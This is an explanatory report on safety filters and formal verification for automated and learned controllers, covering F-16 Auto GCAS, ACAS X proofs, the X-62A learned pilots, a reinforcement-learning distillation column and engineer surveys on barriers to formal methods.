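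A team at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) devised Auto GCAS in the 1980s, and it worked by the early 1990s. The programme then stalled for about ten years because of an analysis of accident data, rather than a problem in control theory. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted accidents but left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft involved pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. Combat and mechanical failures caused fewer deaths. Mapes calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, and the Air Force approved it for some of its fighters.

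The problem was large enough to justify the effort. DefenceTalk reports 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground while under control, killing 24 people.

### The rule against interfering with the pilot

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

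Under the first two requirements, the recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground. They concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, it would fall more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

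Pilots' tolerance for false recoveries limited how conservative the filter could be. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A filter with larger safety margins could therefore have saved fewer lives, even if it prevented more crashes in simulation.

The exceptions also limit what anyone could prove. A theorem that the aircraft never hits the ground cannot cover landings, when the filter is inactive, or flights on which the pilot has turned the filter off.

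### Evidence from tests and service

The published evidence for Auto GCAS comes from flight tests and service experience. The main test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries are representative of the ones pilots need in service, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. That rate would meet the IEC 61508 numerical limit for a rarely used function at SIL 2, but not at SIL 3.

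A proof for a realistic model of the aircraft is much harder. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a simplified version of the problem as a benchmark for verification researchers and classifies it as "hard". The model has 16 state variables. Its aerodynamic forces come from tables of wind-tunnel data, which makes the equations non-smooth, and some test cases change the aerodynamic coefficients by 40% or more to represent uncertainty about the payload. The benchmark's recovery logic is unrelated to the real system's code. By then, the real system had been in service for four years and had saved seven pilots.

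Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits the company's system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16s, so the number of lives saved has already passed the forecast.

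Crediting the system with a save requires judging whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot might have pulled up a second later. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Comparing crash rates per flying hour before and after installation would test that figure better than a list of saves.

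### Extending Auto GCAS to other aircraft

Auto GCAS was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and the F-35 received it in 2019. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The order in the Israeli announcement was worth tens of millions of dollars.

Even a proven filter needs new integration work for each version of the aircraft. The first installations went to F-16s with compatible digital flight computers, and older models needed a separate development and test programme. Taiwan's government, which is still waiting for the system, asked the chief of staff of the US Air Force to speed up installation after one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. The two sides have been testing new flight-control software since July (自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026)).

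Choosing a backup is also more complicated on other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe experimental designs that choose among three or more manoeuvres to keep small drones and cargo aircraft from hitting the ground, and a related system that chooses among nine to avoid mid-air collisions between fighters. AFRL described the combined system for avoiding ground and air collisions as still "near transition" to service, although the ground system was already flying on two types of fighter.

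### ACAS X: proving what good advice looks like

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners, developed under the FAA's lead to replace the one that large passenger aircraft must carry today. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either, and the pilot carries out the advice. It is not strictly a filter, because it does not override commands. But it raises the same problem as a learned controller, because its logic is a huge table of scores that nobody can check by reading. A computer optimised the scores for each possible piece of advice, using developers' estimates of how aircraft are likely to move.

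In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed run 13, a development version of ACAS X. They counted two aircraft as colliding if they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No system can prevent every such collision, because two aircraft may already be too close when they first detect each other, so the team asked in which situations a given piece of advice is safe.

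Suppose an aircraft is flying level and gets the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or v = 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a = g/4 or more. After t seconds, once the aircraft has reached the advised speed, it has climbed at least

vt − v²/(2a).

If another aircraft at the same height will come within 500 feet horizontally in ten seconds, a pilot who responds immediately gains about 211 feet of vertical separation, which is enough. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the separation is only 86 feet, which counts as a collision. The model is stricter than this because it also allows for the pilot moving in the wrong direction during the delay.

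The team turned this reasoning into formulas for the safe region of each piece of advice. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that two aircraft in the safe region will not collide if the pilot follows the advice. The proof assumes that the system has the exact positions and speeds, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's aircraft does not turn.

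They then compared the formulas with the table at all 648.6 billion of its grid points, each a combination of distance, speed, direction and earlier advice. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the points (about 15 billion) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside its safe region although other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points where no available advice was provably safe.

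In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table issues an advisory to stop climbing, and if the climbing pilot follows it, the aircraft pass within 67 feet vertically. The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of when the two would meet, so the developers began to improve that estimate.

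Most of the 15 billion points do not represent crashes. The analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. When the team later allowed for these changes, the number of counterexamples fell to hundreds of millions or fewer, depending on the assumed pilot behaviour. The comparison may also have missed some problems, because it covered only the grid points, although the system interpolates between them in flight, and it left out the adjustments ACAS X makes for nearby ground and for coordination with other equipped aircraft.

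The analysis was useful partly because it took place during development, while the developers could still change the table. According to *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017), ACAS X had from 2013 an independent verification team that began to develop formal proofs. The counterexamples also gave the developers difficult cases for simulation.

Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions at run time as a verified filter around the optimised table. The filter would replace any advice that failed the check whenever safe advice was available. In 2015 they were still discussing this option and two others with the developers. Without such a step, the theorem describes which advice is safe but does not guarantee that the system will give it.

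### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to fly with experimental controllers. In December 2022, learned controllers flew it for the first time under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the controllers (DARPA (2023)). In September 2023, a learned controller flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second.

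The aircraft's protection system was much older than the controllers. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot said that things still look as if they are going wrong for a moment after a trip, but that the trips protect the aircraft very well. The school could therefore classify all of the flights as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

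The programme is good practical evidence that engineers can change a controller quickly while keeping its safety filter fixed. In less than a year, the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, while the core of the safety-trip system stayed the same. No company with a conventional approval process could retest an aircraft from the beginning at that pace.

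AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the controller during the dogfights. This does not show how often the automatic trips activated, and 21 flights are too few to show much about rare failures.

The trips protect the aircraft's operating limits, and the final backup is a trained test pilot who can see the other aircraft. Later trials have also kept a person involved. The X-62A has autonomously intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (DefenseScoop). A separate group of F-16s modified for AI control began flying in 2026 with a human supervising (D'Urso, 2026, in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

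### A taxiing aircraft

In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Boeing and Collins Aerospace worked on a slower problem, steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller used these estimates to steer.

The demonstration used several different monitors around the network, in an architecture based on an early edition of ASTM F3269, because a filter that relied on the network's estimates would have shared its errors. The engineers generated some of the critical components automatically from formal specifications. The system stayed safe when the network contained defects.

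This is closer to the purpose of a safety filter than Auto GCAS is, because the component being monitored was learned. The setting was favourable because an aircraft on the ground can stop. The formal methods covered only selected components, so they did not prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway under every condition.

### A chemical plant and commercial products

The clearest industrial use of a learned controller among these cases is on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller run the column for 35 days. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after almost a year of further operation. The companies reported that it kept the product within specification and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

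Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator and checked it before connecting it to the plant. The controller's adoption did not depend on a formally verified filter. Conditions in a distillation column change slowly enough for operators to notice a problem and take over, and chemical plants normally also have alarms, interlocks and a separate shutdown system.

Suppliers are also selling parts of the solution. 3Laws, which grew out of Caltech research on barrier functions, offers software that filters the commands of mobile robots. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS has worked on a safety architecture for Hitachi, and Nvidia markets Halos for Robotics to robot makers. Such offers show that suppliers expect demand, but a sale or partnership is weak evidence of adoption. A certificate for a software component also would not cover a customer's brakes, sensors or floor.

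### What the successful cases have in common

The table compares the five systems that have flown or operated, or that engineers have analysed in detail.

| System | Main controller | Protection | Role of formal proof | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | One automatic recovery manoeuvre | Case rests on tests and service record | In service since 2014 |
| ACAS X, run 13 | Human pilot | Advice from an optimised table | Safe regions proved, but the table sometimes departs from them | Development version |
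| X-62A | Learned controllers | Over 200 limits and a safety pilot | Case rests on earlier use and flight tests | Research flights |
| Taxiing aircraft | Conventional steering with a learned position estimate | Independent monitors and a fallback | Some components generated from formal specifications | Demonstration |
| ENEOS distillation column | Reinforcement learning | Operators and conventional plant protection | Case rests on simulation and field tests | Adopted in 2023 |

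None of the five systems is known to be in regular service with both a learned controller and a filter with a proved safe set. The two in regular service entered it without a published proof, and the most thorough proof covers advice that the system did not always give.

The number of state variables limits what engineers can prove about a filter more than what they can put into service. Safe sets are easier to compute for machines with few variables, and Jeannin and colleagues could prove their result because they reduced a three-dimensional encounter between two aircraft to a problem in a single vertical plane. But Auto GCAS protects an aircraft that takes 16 variables to model, and it does so by predicting one manoeuvre.

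Having an obvious backup action seems to matter more. A fighter can pull up, a taxiing aircraft can stop, and an operator can take over a distillation column. The X-62A has no simple automatic action that ends every dangerous situation, so it carries a safety pilot. Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the best escape direction depends on what the other pilot does. This may be one reason the combined ground-and-air system took longer to reach service.

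Adoption is also easier when one organization controls the whole system. The US Air Force owns its F-16s, trains the pilots, keeps the accident records and approves changes to its aircraft. It could weigh the cost of Auto GCAS against the aircraft it would otherwise lose, and did not need a supplier, an operator and an outside certifier to agree on who was responsible for each assumption. The Test Pilot School had similar control over the X-62A. At ENEOS Materials, the plant's owner could observe the controller for a year before adopting it.

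These advantages are not enough to ensure quick adoption. Amazon's proposed supervisor was still in development in March 2026, even though Amazon controls its warehouses, robots and software, and a warehouse robot can usually stop. Auto GCAS had a working design, an obvious backup and a single owner in the early 1990s, but took two more decades to enter service. Its adoption also required evidence that the accidents it prevented were common and expensive.

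These comparisons all draw on a biased sample. Companies announce successful trials but have little reason to describe a filter that stopped the machine too often, cost too much to certify or failed to convince an assessor. If ten companies tried the same design and nine gave up, the public record might contain one success and no failures. The abandoned projects could have had the same simple backups and the same control over the whole machine, in which case these features would not explain the success.

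Auto GCAS illustrates the survivorship bias in this evidence. If nobody had reopened the accident data in 2003, it would probably be a cancelled programme that few people cite as evidence about safety filters. Publicly funded programmes could help correct the bias. Agencies usually name the participants at the start, so a researcher could follow every project, including those that never published a result.

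## What surveys of engineers report

Surveys can reach engineers whose projects never became public, including some who decided against formal proof, but none of the main surveys includes questions about safety filters. Three cover formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems, and another covers advanced control methods. The results suggest which difficulties a filter project would share with other projects that use these methods, but they cannot show how many companies have considered a filter and rejected it, or whether they did so because the filter was too conservative or the disturbance bound was uncertain.

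### Interviews in US aerospace

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 people from companies, government customers and certification authorities. AFRL, the laboratory behind Auto GCAS, paid for the work. The study team, at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, chose people and organisations known to be interested in formal methods. Eleven interviewees also worked for Rockwell Collins, and only one worked for the FAA. Fourteen were experts, nine were novices, and the rest were users or their managers.

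The interviewers asked an open question about current barriers to industrial adoption and received 120 answers. The project's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, lists education as the most common barrier with 27 answers, followed by tools with 20 and the "industrial environment" (schedules, contracts and changes of staff) with 16. Cost was the least common, with 6 answers.

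Besides courses in writing proofs, some interviewees wanted training in how to evaluate formal evidence for certification. A safety filter's assessor would need this training to judge a disturbance bound or a terminal set. Others worried that certification based on formal analysis might not stand up in court. Four comments were complaints that formal methods earned no certification credit, although DO-333 already allowed it. This may have been partly because few developers or assessors had tried to use the new rules.

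Eighteen of the 31 interviewees said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years. However, the study counted static code analysis, in which a tool searches source code for errors without running it, as a formal method. A company could report growth without ever proving that a machine stays in a safe set.

### Two larger surveys

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018, revised 2020), Gleirscher and Marmsoler collected 216 responses to an online questionnaire between August 2017 and March 2019. They advertised it in professional groups and on mailing lists, including some about safety standards, and estimate that 1–2% of the people they reached replied. Half of the respondents had applied formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants.

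Respondents rated each of seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Scalability, the ability to handle large and varied systems, ranked as the toughest, followed by skills and education. Experienced respondents rated scalability as tough more often than beginners did, so the concern is probably not just a misconception among people who have never tried the methods.

A filter is harder to scale to more state variables than to more code, and a survey of software engineers provides little evidence about scaling to more state variables.

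Respondents had used formal methods least for dynamical systems, the subject of a filter's invariance proof, and more of them planned to reduce this use than to increase it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest that their sample contained too few control engineers, or that the methods for such systems are less well known and have weaker tools. Either explanation suggests that a filter project would be hard to staff, because it needs people who understand both proofs and dynamical systems.

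Respondents who planned to use formal methods less thought that poor tools and the difficulty of transferring a proof from a model to the real system were tougher obstacles than a lack of skills. The difficulty of transferring proofs is close to the main theoretical weakness of safety filters, although the question covered the gap between a model and program code as well as the gap between a model and a machine.

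Respondents with more experience of a formal method were more likely to plan to use it again. This could mean that people come to value these methods once they have learned them, or that those who disliked them gave up early and never gained much experience.

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received replies in June 2020 from 130 of the 170 prominent specialists invited. The organisers started with people involved in a conference series on industrial formal methods, then added other leading figures. The high response rate makes the results a good record of what specialists believed, but specialists may blame a lack of training more readily than a weakness in their methods.

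About 68% of the experts surveyed thought formal methods were only partly ready for extensive industrial use, and 27% thought they were fully ready. Most expected a financial return in the medium or long term, while 15% expected an immediate one. A manager with a one-year budget could therefore agree with the experts and still decline to invest.

The experts also chose the stages of development at which formal methods would be most useful. Generating test cases ranked first, chosen by 78%. Monitoring software at run time, the option closest to a safety filter, ranked eighth of eleven, chosen by 43%. Each expert could choose up to eight stages, so the experts gave run-time monitoring a low priority but did not reject it. The ranking suggests that many companies will first use formal methods to improve their existing tests.

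### Comparing the reasons

The surveys asked different questions, so their figures are not on a common scale. The table matches the closest answers.

| Reason | Davis: answers out of 120 | Gleirscher and Marmsoler: rating or comment | Garavel and colleagues: experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 27 | Second toughest | 71.5% (engineers lack training) |
| Tools | 20 | A top obstacle for people planning less use | 66.9% (limited and poorly maintained) |
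| Organisational habit | 16 (industrial environment) | Respondents added fit with existing processes | 62.3% (developers reluctant to change) |
| Regulators' acceptance | 11 | Regulators are a weak motive for use | 46.9% (poor fit with certification) |
| Unclear benefit | 8 | Respondents added reputation and evidence | 36.9% (benefits not marketed enough) |
| Cost | 6 | Respondents added resources | 26.9% (too costly, no immediate value) |

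Skills and tools stand out as obstacles across the three surveys, even though the teams recruited people in different ways. It is also not clear who should develop the tools. In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 39% of experts wanted universities to develop usable tools, while 36% thought universities should stop at prototypes and leave professional tools to industry. A manufacturer that has to support a machine for 20 years takes a risk if its filter depends on software that a research group may stop maintaining.

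The low ranking of cost is less convincing. Companies pay for training, new tools and project delays, so some of the answers in the first three rows are also about money. Most respondents used or developed formal methods and do not necessarily approve budgets. Experts who believe a method pays for itself are also unlikely to name its price as the main obstacle.

Respondents made two different complaints about regulators. Some wanted credit for proofs they had chosen to produce, while others observed that regulators gave companies little reason to produce any. A regulator could solve the first problem without affecting the second. For safety filters, credit matters more, because a company that wants to use a learned controller already has a reason to look for a safety argument.

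*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 30 practitioners from industry and academia about deductive verification, in which a developer proves by logical reasoning that a program meets its specification. Besides the need for expertise, the interviews revealed problems with maintaining proofs, controlling automated tools and using them comfortably. Respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's earlier survey considered maintenance the least difficult obstacle, but users of theorem provers rated it as tough more often than users of model checkers, which are more automated. After a change, an engineer can rerun a model checker but may have to repair a proof guided by hand, as the seL4 team found.

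Chiari (2025) still lists poor scalability, difficulty of use and a steep learning curve among the well-documented barriers to adoption. AI provers now reduce the need for specialists who can complete a proof, but companies still need engineers who can judge whether a theorem applies to the machine.

### What control engineers consider useful

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), a worldwide association of control engineers, surveyed its Industry Committee in March 2018. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 66 of the 77 members replied. Most members worked in industry or had spent much of their careers there. The respondents rated the present and future impact of 16 kinds of control technology. The survey therefore measures their opinions of each technology, not how many companies had installed it.

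The table shows six of the results, including the low ratings published by IFAC (2019). PID control, the simplest method listed, corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change.

| Method | High impact | Low or no impact | High impact expected in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
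| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| Hybrid systems | 11% | 68% | 33% |

Model predictive control uses a model to plan a sequence of commands within limits, applies the first command and then plans again. A predictive safety filter works in much the same way, so a company that already uses model predictive control has some of the models, solvers and staff that a filter needs. The predictive filter is therefore probably the easiest formal design for such a company to introduce.

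Industrial predictive control resembles safety filtering only in part. Samad and colleagues describe ethylene plants that run 15 to 30 predictive controllers, each acting every 30 to 60 seconds. In 30 seconds, the vehicle in the braking example would travel 180 m. Model predictive control also has faster applications, such as General Motors' mass-produced turbocharged engines. But a controller that keeps an engine efficient does not need a terminal set or a proof that a safe plan will always exist.

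Companies adopted the method because it brought gains they could measure. Plantwide control of this kind typically raises an ethylene plant's production by $1.5–3 million a year, which the owner can see in the accounts. A safety filter mainly prevents accidents, and its owner may have to wait years to measure that benefit. The owner could see a gain sooner if the filter makes it possible to use a more productive learned controller.

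Control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability draw mainly on nonlinear control, which the committee rated much lower. An engineer who proposes one of these filters may therefore have to persuade colleagues who have never seen the underlying theory succeed. Opinions varied by sector, with 36% of the 14 respondents with an aerospace background seeing a high impact from nonlinear control, compared with 9% of the 34 from the process industries. The groups are small, so the difference amounts to only a few people, but it is consistent with the work in each sector, since aircraft designers must handle nonlinear motion while refinery engineers can usually work with linear models.

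Respondents can also give a method low ratings because they don't know of its successful uses. About a quarter of respondents rated the impact of robust control as high, yet Seagate had used it in billions of hard-disk components since 2007. Samad and colleagues add that companies often keep such uses confidential. Some formally designed filters could therefore be in service without the public knowing.

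Some industries can try new control methods more easily than others. A refinery can keep an engineer on site to adjust a controller made for one reactor. A carmaker installs the same controller in hundreds of thousands of vehicles and may need a recall to change it. The carmaker therefore has to validate the design more thoroughly before sale. Samad and colleagues attribute the continued use of PID-based flight control in airliners at least partly to certification and the time verification takes.

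In a separate IFAC survey, 79 respondents ranked 12 reasons for improving the next generation of products and processes. Cost reduction was among the top three in seven of eight sectors and came first in aerospace, energy and the process industries. Availability and reliability also ranked in the top three in those three sectors. A conservative filter that often stops a machine would raise costs and reduce availability. The IFAC survey is a better guide to business priorities than the formal-methods surveys, although its question was about improvements in general.

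Researchers and companies also have fewer opportunities to learn from each other than before. In the 1960s, people from industry held most leadership posts in the main US-based society for control engineers, but they held none from 2011 until at least 2019. Research on learned controllers has meanwhile grown quickly. Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers in one series of conference sessions that began in 2016. Companies still invest in control, and their control patents grew more than twice as fast as patents overall between 1998 and 2017. The difficulty of moving ideas between the two groups seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest in new technology.

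### Learned components and trust

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) summarises discussions at a one-day workshop that the US National Science Foundation supported at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Most participants were academics, including several who work on safety filters. Only two people on the published list came from companies, so the participants saw industry largely from the outside. The report does not count how many participants held each opinion.

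Participants considered formal verification hard to scale and warned that systems can fail when nobody has stated the assumptions behind a model. They also thought that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe by making it too cautious. For example, a car that brakes hard for every possible pedestrian may be hit from behind. These concerns match the weaknesses of safety filters more closely than anything in the formal-methods surveys. Participants also called for new ways to certify systems in which perception and control are closely linked.

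According to the workshop report, progress is slow because companies find it difficult to make money from safety, so the AI industry gives it a lower priority. This argument also supports more public funding for the people who wrote the report, and it applies more to some organizations than others. The US Air Force had a direct financial reason to pay for Auto GCAS, but a robot supplier that bears little of the cost of an accident has less financial reason to invest in safety.

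Control Global's *Why industrial AI adoption stalls and how to unstick it* (2026) describes an informal poll at a 2026 conference for customers of Yokogawa, the company that automated the ENEOS distillation column. A moderator asked the audience which words they associated with barriers to industrial AI, and the most prominent answers were "fear, trust and context". The article gives no vote counts, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

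The moderator linked these answers to the fear of AI intervening in a critical operation and to distrust of systems that operators did not build. A filter could ease that fear by limiting what the learned controller can do. But the filter also overrides commands automatically, and an outside specialist will usually design it, so operators may distrust it for the same reasons, especially if it stops the plant when they see no danger.
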